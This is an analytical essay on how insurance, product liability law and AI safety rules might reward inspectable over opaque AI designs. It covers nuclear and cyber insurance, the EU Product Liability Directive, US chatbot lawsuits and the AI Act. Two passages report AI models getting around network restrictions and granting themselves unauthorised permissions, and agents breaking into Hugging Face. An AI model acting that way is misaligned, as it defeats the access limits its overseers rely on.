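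Insurers sometimes disagreed on what was safe. In 1895 the Boston area had nine different standards for sprinkler pipes and spacing, which led insurers and sprinkler makers to found the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Insurers had also founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity.

The mill owners had stronger reasons to cooperate than AI developers have. A fire destroyed the owner's building and stopped production, so the owner wanted to prevent it even without the threat of a lawsuit, whereas an AI failure may hurt only people unconnected to the developer. Inspectors could also see whether a mill had thick beams, and they could learn from many fires whether thick beams worked.

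### Nuclear power

Nuclear insurers had almost no accidents to learn from. In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance, which insurers were reluctant to provide. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to buy cover, limited their total liability and had the government pay for losses above the private cover. Insurers pooled their money to share the risk, an arrangement that survives as American Nuclear Insurers.

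The pool employs nuclear engineers and seems able to judge individual plants. Trout reports that its ratings correlate with those of the federal regulator and the industry's own safety body. He also cites a 1981 study, which found that the pool's premiums implied one serious reactor accident every 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had estimated one every 20,000 years, and a 1992 review of the record found that the insurers had been closer. The comparison may make the insurers look more accurate than they were, because the 1981 study appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, which the 1975 report could not have taken into account.

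The government was already licensing and inspecting every plant, so the insurers' effect on safety is difficult to separate from the regulator's, and good ratings don't prove that insurance made reactors safer. Insurers also had little influence on which type of reactor the industry used. The Navy and the early manufacturers had largely settled on light-water reactors before the insurers arrived, and a surcharge for running a plant poorly gave owners no reason to build a different type.

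Since 1975, all operators have also had to contribute if an accident at any plant causes more damage than that plant's private insurance covers. Each company therefore has a financial stake in its competitors' safety. Yet the industry set up its own safety body and a mutual insurer only after Three Mile Island. Trout concludes that having to pay after a disaster gives operators a weaker incentive than paying premiums beforehand.

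### A compulsory mutual for frontier AI

Trout's proposal for AI adapts the nuclear model. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or an attack with biological weapons. Each developer would need at least about $2bn of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating, and could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The government would encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly at a higher price if they did not.

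He contrasts this with a law requiring many AI businesses to carry about $100m of cover for all kinds of harm. Insurers would compete for this business, exclude catastrophes if they could, and wait for claims before working out what to charge. The largest developers would use captives, which are insurers they own. His narrower proposal would create one insurer with a few very large customers and a strong reason to study how their systems might fail.

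The proposal looks affordable. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge perhaps 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. He expects the ordinary market to fail well above $500m. If a mutual charged 10%, $2bn of cover would cost $200m a year, or 0.8% of the cost of a $25bn training run.

For the same reason, savings on the premium alone could not cover the cost of a different architecture. Even if the mutual insured a readable model for free, the developer would save only $200m a year. The cheaper of the two methods for reading signals or circuits throughout a language model multiplies training costs by at least eight, which would add $175bn to that training run. A discount could fund safeguards such as more testing, better security or a slower release, but the model would remain opaque.

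The mutual could go further and refuse to cover opaque models, which would amount to a ban because insurance would be compulsory. But the companies that build those models would own the mutual, so they would be voting to close their own business. The mill owners' mutual, by contrast, could demand better floors because its members could install them and keep making cloth.

Trout identifies a related problem with negligence law, under which courts often judge a company's care by what the rest of its industry does. If one insurer covers the whole industry, research that raises this standard could expose all its customers to more lawsuits, so the insurer might help them reach the existing standard but resist a higher one. Under strict liability, the insurer pays for accidents whether or not its customers met the standard, so it has a better reason to support a safer design. Trout also argues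 that clearer and stricter liability makes it harder for insurers to save money through legal manoeuvres.

### What happened with cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would discover which protections worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that the market grew but did little to improve security.

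Most insurers never learned to judge a company's defences. They sent long questionnaires asking, for example, whether the company encrypted its data. A company could truthfully say yes even if it had set up the encryption badly. Insurers therefore based most premiums on revenue and industry, so better security saved a customer very little. This is the flat premium in the table, under which even a firm that can pay in full prefers the riskier design.

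Past claims were also a poor guide to the future, because companies hid many attacks and attackers changed their methods. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surged in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) reports that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums in response. It also reports that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes discouraged written records of what had gone wrong, because people harmed by the attack could use them in court. Insurers therefore lost the evidence they needed to learn which protections worked.

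An insurer with this habit might not welcome inspectable AI, whose readable records could also help victims in court.

Trout replies that cyber insurers priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3bn in insured losses, yet the industry's claims and related costs came to only 32% of its premiums that year. He attributes the later rise in losses to the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected computers, but part of that rise came in 2019, before the pandemic. More importantly, an insurer can make a profit overall while charging careful and careless customers the same, and Trout accepts that his figures don't show whether insurers priced individual customers correctly.

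Insurers had at least one success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer can check for it far more easily than it can assess the security of a whole network, though a company may leave it off for some old accounts. AI insurers could similarly require a verified limit on how much money an agent may spend, but they would find it much harder to set a condition for how well anyone understands the agent.

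Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI to be harder to insure than computer networks. Driverless cars are one exception, because their crashes are visible and fairly frequent, so insurers can model them reliably. For most other AI, Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests first. They note that Congress did not order companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after the meeting where participants placed their hopes in insurers.

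### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurance for AI in 2026 was accidental. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports an estimate by the broker Aon that more than 90% of insured AI risks fell under ordinary business policies that did not mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. A company with such a policy pays nothing extra for using a riskier model, because the insurer never asked which model it uses.

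Insurers have begun to close this gap by excluding AI. Since January 2026 they have been able to add standard generative-AI exclusions written by Verisk, which writes policy wording for much of the American industry. The broadest applies to injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state officials had approved over 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI.

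Insurers have so far done less than these filings allow. An insurer has to file its wording before using it, and may file the same exclusion in dozens of states. AIG said it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions as still limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to leading insurers to oppose the exclusions and said it would advise clients to consider other insurers if theirs imposed one.

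The standard exclusions don't reward inspectable design, because they depend on whether a system generates content. They apply to a language model with a layer of named concepts just as they do to an ordinary one, but not to a model that only scores loan applications, even if nobody at the bank can understand how it works.

CSIS calls this regulation "by withdrawal" and argues that for many American businesses an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That is probably too strong. Businesses rapidly increased their spending on frontier AI in 2025, when hardly any of them had a policy written for it. Companies seem willing to use AI and hope that an older policy will cover any damage.

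Specialist cover for AI exists, but the amounts on offer are small. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re, which also insures other insurers, offers up to $50m for errors by AI models. Insurers that specialise in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. They have a commercial interest in large estimates, but even the $100m accident in the running example would cost twice Munich Re's limit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the biggest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody offers it.

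Insurers often set the terms of these specialist policies by running simulations to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. This is better than a questionnaire, and it could reward a developer whose system fails less. But the tests measure behaviour, so an inspectable model gets a lower premium only if it also performs better.

Anthropic's share offering drew attention to the lack of insurance cover. Bloomberg Law reports that the company's disclosures describe models getting around network restrictions and granting themselves permissions they had not been given. Anthropic also conceded that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". An insurer would have to decide whether to charge for that uncertainty or exclude it from cover.

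### Policies that exclude "black-box" systems

According to Bloomberg Law, some specialist policies go further than excluding generative AI and exclude "black-box" systems that the insured company can't explain. This appears to be the closest the insurance market comes to a rule favouring inspectable design. But the article names no insurer and quotes only the term "black-box" from the policies, so it is unclear how common these exclusions are or what they require.

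The clause's effect depends almost entirely on what counts as an explanation. If a list of the most influential inputs is enough, a bank can keep its opaque lending model and buy software that calculates Shapley values. If the company has to trace how the model reached its answer, today's commercial language models all fail. It is unclear whether Steerling-8B would pass, because only its last step is readable. The clause might also require an explanation from a hospital that bought its model and has never had access to the model's internals.

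Courts would probably favour the weaker reading because, as Trout notes, they tend to interpret ambiguous insurance contracts in the customer's favour. An insurer that wanted to exclude opaque models with post-hoc explanations would have to say so clearly and would then lose most of the customers who want AI insurance.

Suppose an insurer did write such an exclusion, and the firm with $30m can insure the inspectable design for $0.6m a year but can't insure the opaque one. The firm keeps $8.4m with the inspectable design and insurance, and expects to keep $9.4m with the opaque design and no insurance. It therefore still chooses the opaque design. The exclusion changes only who pays for the harm, since the victims now have no insurer to pay them and can claim only against the firm's $30m.

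The answer changes if the firm's customers insist on insurance. If the firm loses a share of its sales without it, and its accident risk falls in proportion, the inspectable design becomes more profitable once that share exceeds about 11%. Large companies and public bodies often require their suppliers to carry insurance, so a clear exclusion could have a real effect on firms that sell to them. The effect would be smaller while those firms can meet the requirement with an ordinary policy that doesn't mention AI.

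A lender that lost its insurance cover could switch to a readable scoring model, but a law firm that summarises documents with a chatbot would have to use the chatbot uninsured or do the work by hand.

### When many firms rely on one model

Insurers also worry about AI because so many customers depend on the same few models. Insurance works best when losses are independent, so that premiums from the many customers without losses in a given year can cover the few who have them. Trout and colleagues warn that the dominance of three model providers could cause many customers to have AI losses at the same time.

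Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1m through an AI failure. It expects to pay $10m a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed $20m less than once in 500 years. But if all the firms use one model and a single fault would hit them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1bn in the other. Its average annual payout is the same, but the insurer now needs $1bn in reserve instead of about $20m. If investors want 5% a year on that reserve, the premium for each firm rises from $11,000 to $60,000.

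This gives uncommon designs an advantage. A firm that chose an unusual inspectable model could save $49,000 a year in premiums even if that model was no safer than the popular one. The advantage would shrink if the inspectable model became popular too, or if the two models tended to make the same mistakes, which is quite possible if their developers trained them on similar data.

Insurers would create the advantage only if they charged for this risk, and they may prefer not to cover it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect them to exclude some shared failures or limit how much AI cover they sell, as they did after finding that thousands of their cyber customers relied on the same operating system or cloud provider. Trout and colleagues think AI cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if insurers share incident data and model large shared losses. But for now they recommend excluding risks that insurers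 can't yet handle, including losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. With that exclusion, a firm using the most popular model would pay about the same premium as one using a rare model, and wouldn't be covered for losses if the popular model failed.

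## Liability law for AI at the end of 2026

A firm gains little from insuring against AI accidents, or from choosing a design that causes fewer of them, unless the people it injures can win in court. Winning should become easier in Europe from December 2026. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985 and makes software companies liable for defective products even if they took reasonable care. Its effect on safe-by-design AI depends on whether opaque designs become more expensive to defend in court than inspectable ones.

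### What the European directive covers

The directive applies to products put on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original wording set the start date a day later, but the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) set out a correction. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the new rules can apply to an older AI system if an update or its continued learning changes it substantially.

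The recitals of the adopted text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which explain its articles, make clear that software is a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, however, so there is some doubt about whether the directive covers a chatbot's advice. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's bad advice seems similar, but software generates it anew for each user, so a court might treat it as a malfunction.

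If a company builds its product on another firm's defective AI model, the victim can claim the full amount from either of them. The firm that chose the model's architecture is therefore liable even when a small company sold the final product and can't pay. The model's provider is not liable if it proves that the fault lay in its customer's design or instructions. Neither firm can avoid paying the victim by contract, and governments can't cap the damages.

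The directive covers a much narrower range of harms. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) concludes that software sold purely to businesses is largely unaffected. The directive does not cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so a bank whose model unfairly rejects an applicant owes nothing under it. It also provides only compensation, not the kind of punitive damages Weil proposed.

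These limits do not help inspectable AI, which is most competitive in lending, hiring and other work with tabular data. The directive puts most pressure on products that can hurt people physically, such as cars, or psychologically, such as chatbots. Medical tools that calculate a risk or dose are an important exception, because they can injure people and often use tabular data.

### How a claimant proves a defect

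A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A manufacturer that designs a product to be able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by pointing to a safer, inspectable rival. The rival might still help to show what level of safety the public is entitled to expect.

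Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer may also have to compile new documents and present them clearly, where this is necessary and proportionate. Germany's new law goes further. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts can also order disclosure from suppliers and other third parties, and can have an expert examine source code or training data without immediately showing it to the other side. Disclosure would help a victim find a test result that the company had ignored, but it would not explain an opaque model's decision, because even a company that discloses every weight may not know the reason.

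The directive therefore requires courts to presume some things that the claimant can't prove. They must presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence it must disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctions, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The second case includes products that lack the logging equipment required by law. If the claimant has established a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

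The most important presumption for opaque AI applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of the complexity that can justify this, and mention cases in which the claimant would otherwise have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The claimant doesn't have to explain why those workings are hard to understand. The manufacturer can still rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

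### One injury and two designs

Suppose an app tells a woman with diabetes to take 12 units of insulin, and she collapses from low blood sugar soon after taking them. Her expert thinks she needed only 6. The manufacturer thinks the dose was reasonable and blames unusual exercise.

If a neural network calculated the patient's dose, the app's log records what she entered and what the app recommended, but not why it recommended that dose. If her expert runs the app on a few hundred similar cases and finds several doses that look too high, that is probably enough to show that a defect is likely. A court could then reasonably presume a defect, since proving one outright would require explaining the network. The manufacturer can reply that 99.9% of the app's doses in trials were safe, but that average is weak evidence about her dose. The manufacturer can also produce Shapley values, which estimate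 how much each input contributed to the dose, but these would not show whether the network combined the inputs sensibly.

Suppose the app used a readable formula that adds a certain number of units for each input. The record might show that it added 6 units for her meal and another 6 for her age, because the developers had fitted one of its curves to very few patients as old as she is. She could then prove the defect without relying on a presumption. Or the record might show that the second 6 units corrected a high glucose reading that her expert had overlooked. The manufacturer would then have a good defence, although she could still argue that a safe app would have asked about exercise.

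| | Neural network | Readable formula |
|---|---|---|
| What the record shows | Her entries and the dose | Her entries, the dose and how many units each entry added |
| If the design was at fault | She has to show that a defect is likely, and the manufacturer struggles to rebut it | She can prove the defect |
| If the design was sound | The manufacturer may lose anyway | The manufacturer can show how it reached a reasonable dose |

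Better records do give claimants evidence, as companies fear. But the presumption means that opacity protects the manufacturer of a faulty design much less than before. If the design is sound, only the manufacturer of the readable formula can easily show it, so the directive favours inspectable designs mainly by giving them a better defence against mistaken claims.

The size of this advantage depends on how readily courts apply the presumption. In the running example, the opaque design was $0.9m a year more profitable when victims could prove all their cases against the inspectable design but only 30% of those against the opaque one. The inspectable design would become the more profitable one if victims won more than 75% of their cases against the opaque design. A manufacturer that also lost some cases in which its opaque product was not at fault would have a further reason to switch.

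National drafting could affect these percentages. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden dropped the word "excessive" from the difficulty a claimant must face. Jones Day reports that Sweden interprets the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice. But a very low threshold might reduce the advantage of inspectable designs, because courts could then presume defects in any complicated product, even one with readable software.

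A company could also try to avoid the presumption by adding an explanation tool to its opaque model and arguing that proof is no longer excessively difficult. American lenders have used such tools to meet their duty to give reasons. A court that accepted a persuasive but inaccurate explanation would weaken the incentive to build a readable model.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

One defence could favour opaque designs. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the most advanced scientific knowledge available when it released the product, or while it still controlled the product, could not have revealed the defect. The manufacturer of the readable insulin formula could hardly use this defence, because anyone could have inspected the faulty curve, but the manufacturer of the neural network could argue that nobody knows how to find every fault in such a system.

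This argument is weaker than it sounds because the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the particular defect, as Eversheds Sutherland point out. If an expert found the fault by running a few hundred cases, the manufacturer could have found it too. A company that can still update its software must also keep up with new testing methods. The defence seems most likely to succeed for a rare failure that nobody had thought to test for, which is the kind of failure people worry about in frontier AI.

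Governments can remove this defence for particular product categories if they can justify it in the public interest. A government that wanted to encourage inspectable medical AI could remove the defence for opaque dosing software and keep it for readable formulas. It would have to notify the European Commission and then wait up to six months. Jones Day found in June 2026 that Finland's draft law left the defence out altogether, while Sweden and Germany proposed to keep it, partly to make insurance premiums more predictable.

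### Which countries are ready

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and most look likely to be late. About two months before the deadline, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as having finished. Another 12 countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its law on 27 October.

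A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill in November, but the proposed starting date was 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

These delays matter because a directive binds governments, so a victim normally can't rely on it in a claim against a private company. Courts should interpret national law in line with the directive where they can, but they can't rewrite that law. An injured user in Germany may therefore have a much stronger claim than one in Austria, even if they use the same app. It will probably take years to learn how courts apply the presumption to AI, because it covers only products released after the new rules begin.

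### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who had to prove fault. The Council of the European Union (2024) explained that AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity could make it too difficult or expensive for a victim to identify who was responsible and prove a claim.

The proposal would have let courts presume that a company's fault had influenced an AI system's output if the claimant proved the fault and a link between the two was reasonably likely. It could have helped the rejected loan applicant, because it applied to any harm that national law recognised, including discrimination. For systems that the EU classed as high-risk, a company could have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to the evidence and expertise needed to prove the link. That would have rewarded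 inspectable designs quite directly, although a company with an opaque design might have met the condition by documenting it well.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, while it was reconsidering how much it regulated (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Europe now relies more on rules that companies must meet before they sell AI, and leaves most fault-based claims to national law.

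On 22 October 2026, the parties that support European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in the European Parliament over whether to bring back withdrawn AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a law that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

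Fines under the AI Act go to the government and do not compensate victims, so the Act is a poor substitute for liability. The Product Liability Directive will already treat AI companies like other manufacturers when their products injure someone, so new liability rules would add most for financial loss and discrimination. Supporters of new rules overlook the main gap when they make their usual comparison with other manufacturers.

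The idea also has some support in the industry. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. A framework based on what a model can do would apply to both readable and opaque models.

### Britain's consultation

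The directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where product liability still rests on a 1987 law based on the old European rules. On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, proposed treating software and AI as products. Its consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and Legal 500 expects a final report in late 2027. The government will then decide whether to legislate. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU's rules under its post-Brexit arrangements, but had reported no significant progress by September.

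If Parliament classed AI as a product without also making defects easier to prove, a British victim would have a strict liability claim but would still have to show what was wrong with a system that nobody can interpret. The change alone would therefore not make opaque designs more expensive to defend. The Law Commission's review covers the burden of proof and the defence for undiscoverable defects, so its final proposals could address this problem.

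### American law and the reasonable alternative design

American courts come much closer to asking whether a company should have used a different architecture. Product liability is mostly state law, and many states use a test that the American Law Institute set out in 1998. Under this test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The victim usually needs an expert to show that the alternative was feasible. The alternative doesn't need to have been sold, but a product already on the market is the best evidence. In the table-saw case described earlier, Carlos Osorio could point to SawStop.

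Courts weigh the cost of the alternative design against the harm it would have prevented. In the running example, the inspectable design prevents $1.5m of expected harm a year and gives up $1m of value, so a jury could find it reasonable. If the opaque design's advantage grew to $3m, the inspectable one would no longer be a reasonable alternative, and the company would owe nothing for accidents it had taken reasonable steps to prevent. The test therefore stops penalising an opaque design when its commercial advantage becomes large, unless the harm grows too.

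A court might also decide that an inspectable system is a different product. In 1974 a federal appeals court considered a Volkswagen minibus whose passengers sat very close to the front. The court refused to judge the minibus by the crash protection of an ordinary car, because buyers had chosen it for its unusual space. An AI company could similarly argue that an inspectable system with a narrow purpose is not an alternative to a general-purpose chatbot.

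For a loan-scoring model, a reasonable alternative design would be fairly easy to find, but the harm is usually financial, which product liability law generally doesn't cover. For a chatbot, a victim's expert would have to suggest a model with sparse weights, which costs at least 100 times as much to run, or one with a layer of named concepts. The named-concept model is affordable, but the victim would also have to show that it would have prevented the injury. The victim could much more easily argue that the company should have added a filter.

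Some states put more of the burden of proof on the company. Under a 1978 California ruling, a victim can choose to show only that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This has a similar effect to Europe's presumption. The rule should help makers of inspectable designs, who can give clearer evidence about risks, though the maker of a popular chatbot would also have plenty of evidence about benefits.

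### The chatbot cases

The first major test came after Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Google, which had links with the company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also let Garcia argue that Google had supplied a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

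In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They alleged that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. They sought age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025 and argued that he had misused the product. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions were filed in California courts that month. At the start of 2026, no jury had yet decided whether a chatbot's design was defective.

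These families had records of the conversations, so they could bring detailed claims without knowing how the models worked, and opacity did little to protect the companies at this stage. But the alternatives they proposed were safeguards around a model rather than a different kind of model, and the companies responded by adding safeguards. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character Technologies stopped minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. The lawsuits may not have been the only cause, because politicians and regulators were also pressing both companies.

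A defamation case shows how much harder it is to challenge an opaque design as negligent. ChatGPT had falsely linked Mark Walters, a radio presenter, to embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them, and Walters had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. If courts judge each developer by what other developers do, selling an opaque model is not negligent when all developers sell them.

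### Blaming the AI, and proposals in Congress

Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That defence would be particularly useful for opaque systems. A company can still dispute that its system caused the harm or argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the second argument is more plausible when nobody can predict the system's behaviour. The victim must also still prove the rest of the claim.

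Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and reducing liability for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. It would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but claimants would still have to show what was wrong with its design.

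Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their AI, if the developers publish how they trained and tested the model and what it can and can't do well. An opaque model would qualify as easily as a readable one, so developers would have less reason to change a model's architecture. Other proposals would protect developers that pass outside audits.

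But doctors would remain responsible for their own mistakes, so they might still prefer a readable model for tasks where one already performs well, such as calculating a risk score.

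## What AI safety rules demand of a system's design

Safety rules are the most direct way to favour a design because they can keep a product off the market before anyone gets hurt, whereas courts apply liability law after an accident. Congress, for example, required oil tankers to have double hulls. None of the main AI safety laws in Europe or the United States requires an inspectable or provable architecture. They require companies to publish documents, test their models, hire auditors or put a person in charge, and a company can do all of this with a model that nobody understands.

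### Five things a rule can require

A rule can require disclosure, such as a published account of a model's risks. It can require an audit of procedures, which checks whether the company did what it said it would do. It can require test results, or oversight by a person who can overrule the system. It can also require proof that the system meets a specification. The table covers binding rules, including some that are not yet in force.

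| Rule | Disclosure | Outside audit of procedures | Test results | Human oversight | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Yes | For some systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU, most powerful general-purpose models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | Summaries | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | Summaries | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Summaries | No | No |

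### High-risk systems in Europe

Opacity was one reason for the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, explains that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so it is hard to tell whether an employer treated a rejected applicant unfairly.

The Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. The bans apply to uses, so a social-scoring system with ten visible weights is as illegal as a neural network that does the same job. The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. Three articles set out the main design requirements for high-risk systems.

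Article 13 leaves companies considerable room in choosing an architecture. It requires them to design a high-risk system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for the organisation using it to interpret its output. But according to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". *Recital 72* goes further, saying that the design should enable users to understand how the system works, but recitals only guide interpretation and impose no duties. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a way to comply. On that reading, a bank could keep an opaque lending model and add Shapley values to explain its output, as many American lenders do.

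The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to monitor the system, ignore or reverse its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available", so the duty depends on what tools exist for opaque models. People can oversee an opaque model well if they can check its answers independently. For example, a police officer can compare two photographs after a face-recognition system matches them, and the Act generally requires two people to confirm such a match. By contrast, a loan officer who sees only a low score has much less to check.

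Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Companies must declare their accuracy figures, and the article mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, but it does not require proof. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in this article and in the equivalent one for general-purpose models.

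The word "appropriate" could even put inspectable designs at a disadvantage. The European Commission's *Recital 74* links it to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". If opaque systems for reading X-rays keep getting more accurate, regulators may come to expect that accuracy, and an inspectable system that was acceptable in 2027 might no longer be acceptable in 2032. This hardly matters for credit scoring, because the best inspectable models are already about as accurate as opaque ones.

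An amendment of July 2026 gave companies more time to prepare, moving the start date for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the official text of *Article 15* gives a start date of 2 August 2028. European standards bodies are writing the technical detail, and a company that follows their standards will normally count as complying. A standard could still require a lender to have a good reason for choosing an opaque model over an equally accurate readable one, which would come close to Rudin's proposal. Breaking the AI rules could also help a victim's claim under the Product Liability Directive.

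### General-purpose models in Europe

The EU AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The strictest apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, including with deliberate attacks. They must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

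Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign the code's safety chapter promise to write a report before releasing a model, explaining in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. The report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

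The code also lists example safeguards, including a technique that provides strong quantitative guarantees about a model's behavior, which sounds much like the aim of guaranteed safe AI. But the same list includes filtering a model's outputs and training it to refuse requests, and a developer can choose output filtering instead.

### Three state laws in America

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) shows that all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m. They mainly address catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1bn of property.

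Each large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and has to follow it. The developer decides how to measure dangerous capabilities, what level is too high and how to respond. New York came closer to regulating outcomes with a bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced this ban with an approach much like California's.

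Illinois added a requirement for an annual outside audit, starting in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate passed, requires auditors to have access to experts in frontier safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer can't make the auditors' pay depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted copy of their report.

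The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and to withhold the model if it gives dangerous help in more than 2% of tests. An auditor can establish that the developer ran the tests, got 1.5% and followed its rule. The audit mostly doesn't cover whether 2% is far too high. A developer that promises less is also easier to audit, although its critics can read what it promised.

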